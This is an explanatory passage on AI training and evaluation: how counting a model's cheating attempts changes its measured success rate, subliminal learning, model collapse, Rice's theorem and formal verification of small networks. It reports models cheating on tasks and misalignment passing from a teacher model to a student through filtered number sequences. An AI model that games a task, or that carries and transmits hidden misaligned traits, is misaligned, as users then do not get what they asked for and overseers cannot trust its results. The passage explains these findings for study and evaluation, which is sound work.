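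How cheating is counted can change whether a model appears to succeed at a task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4/7) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rate is above 50% in two of the three calculations, so the same attempts can put the task inside or outside the model's time horizon. Each rate is a sensible thing to measure, but only the first shows how often the user gets what she asked for.

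### Faults that pass from model to model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, because it is cheap and they can ask for the kind they need. They can read the text first and remove anything objectionable, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which a teacher told to love cats writes numbers like "845, 778, 982", and a student trained on them may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

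Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*. It also happened when the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Some students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same base model, and a little mathematics shows why. Let both start with parameters *θ*₀, and let the teacher's special training add a small change Δ. For any input, this alters the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the table of numbers that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. The student now takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. With squared error, this step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether it points the same way as the teacher's change, we multiply the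 two together:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it. This holds for any inputs, including numbers unrelated to cats. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different too. The same parameter may then have an unrelated effect, and the argument fails.

The spam filter is a simple example of this. Suppose two filters start out identical, and one raises its bias after training on a lot of lottery spam. If the other is trained to copy the first filter's estimates for messages about meetings, it has to raise its bias as well. It will then rate lottery messages as more likely to be spam, although it was never trained on one.

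Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid subliminal learning by choosing another fine-tuning method. But the paper could cover only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Some of the most reliable examples came from that service.

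A different problem arises when each generation of models trains on text sampled from the previous one. Suppose a rare word makes up one thousandth of all text, and each sample is 1,000 words long. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once a generation has lost the word, no later one can recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lost rare content first and ended up producing nonsense. They called this *model collapse*. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) traces it mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

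The damage depends on the decision to throw the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models no longer collapsed if each generation's output was added to the real data instead of replacing them. For a simple model that fits a straight line, one can calculate the difference. If every generation trains only on the previous one's output, the errors add up, and after *n* generations the error is *n* times the original. If the data accumulate, new errors make up an ever smaller part of the whole, and the error is only

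1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original. However many generations follow, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

A model's error can stop growing and still be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic data may end up worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes a method that adds only the latest model's output, which avoids collapse as long as the share of synthetic data stays small.

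AlphaZero trained on its own games without collapsing, because the rules of chess provided an outside check on each game. A program or a person can provide a similar check for language models by reviewing synthetic text before the next model trains on it.

### Why no test can check every program

No program can examine every other program and correctly determine whether it behaves well. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published with a proof in 1953. The theorem concerns what programs do, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

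The proof uses an older result of Turing's. Suppose somebody had a perfect tester for programs that delete the user's files.

1. Take any program *P*, and write a new program *Q*. It first runs *P* in a sealed-off simulation, where *P* can't touch any real files, and then deletes the user's files.
2. *Q* reaches the deletion only if *P* finishes. So *Q* deletes the files if *P* eventually stops, and leaves them alone if *P* runs for ever.
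3. By testing *Q*, we could therefore find out whether *P* ever stops. As *P* can be any program, we would have a general method for predicting whether programs stop.
4. Turing's work of 1936 rules out such a method. If it existed, someone could write a program that applies it to itself and then does the opposite of the prediction.

The same construction works for other properties, with small changes.

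This theorem rules out a single tester that is right about all programs. It does not prove that nobody can ever verify an AI system, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A tester that may return "I don't know" can be right whenever it does give an answer, and people can still prove things about particular programs, as Knuth did for Euclid's method. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of hand-written code and was around 200,000 lines long.

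Rice's theorem applies equally to hand-written and trained programs, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind to the other. In one respect, a trained network is easier to check. A single pass through the network always finishes in a fixed number of steps, and its inputs are limited in length, so in principle somebody could try them all, as with the small network that added modulo 113. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The practical obstacle to checking such models is the number of prompts, which doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. An agent that runs in a loop, writes programs and stores its own notes without a fixed limit is closer to the general case that the theorem describes.

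Mathematicians can sometimes prove how a smaller network will behave on all its inputs without trying them one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined a family of networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. For dozens of these networks, they proved that within stated ranges of speed and distance, the network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof gives a guarantee against this one danger, even though the people who trained the networks could not have explained why any particular weight had the value it did.
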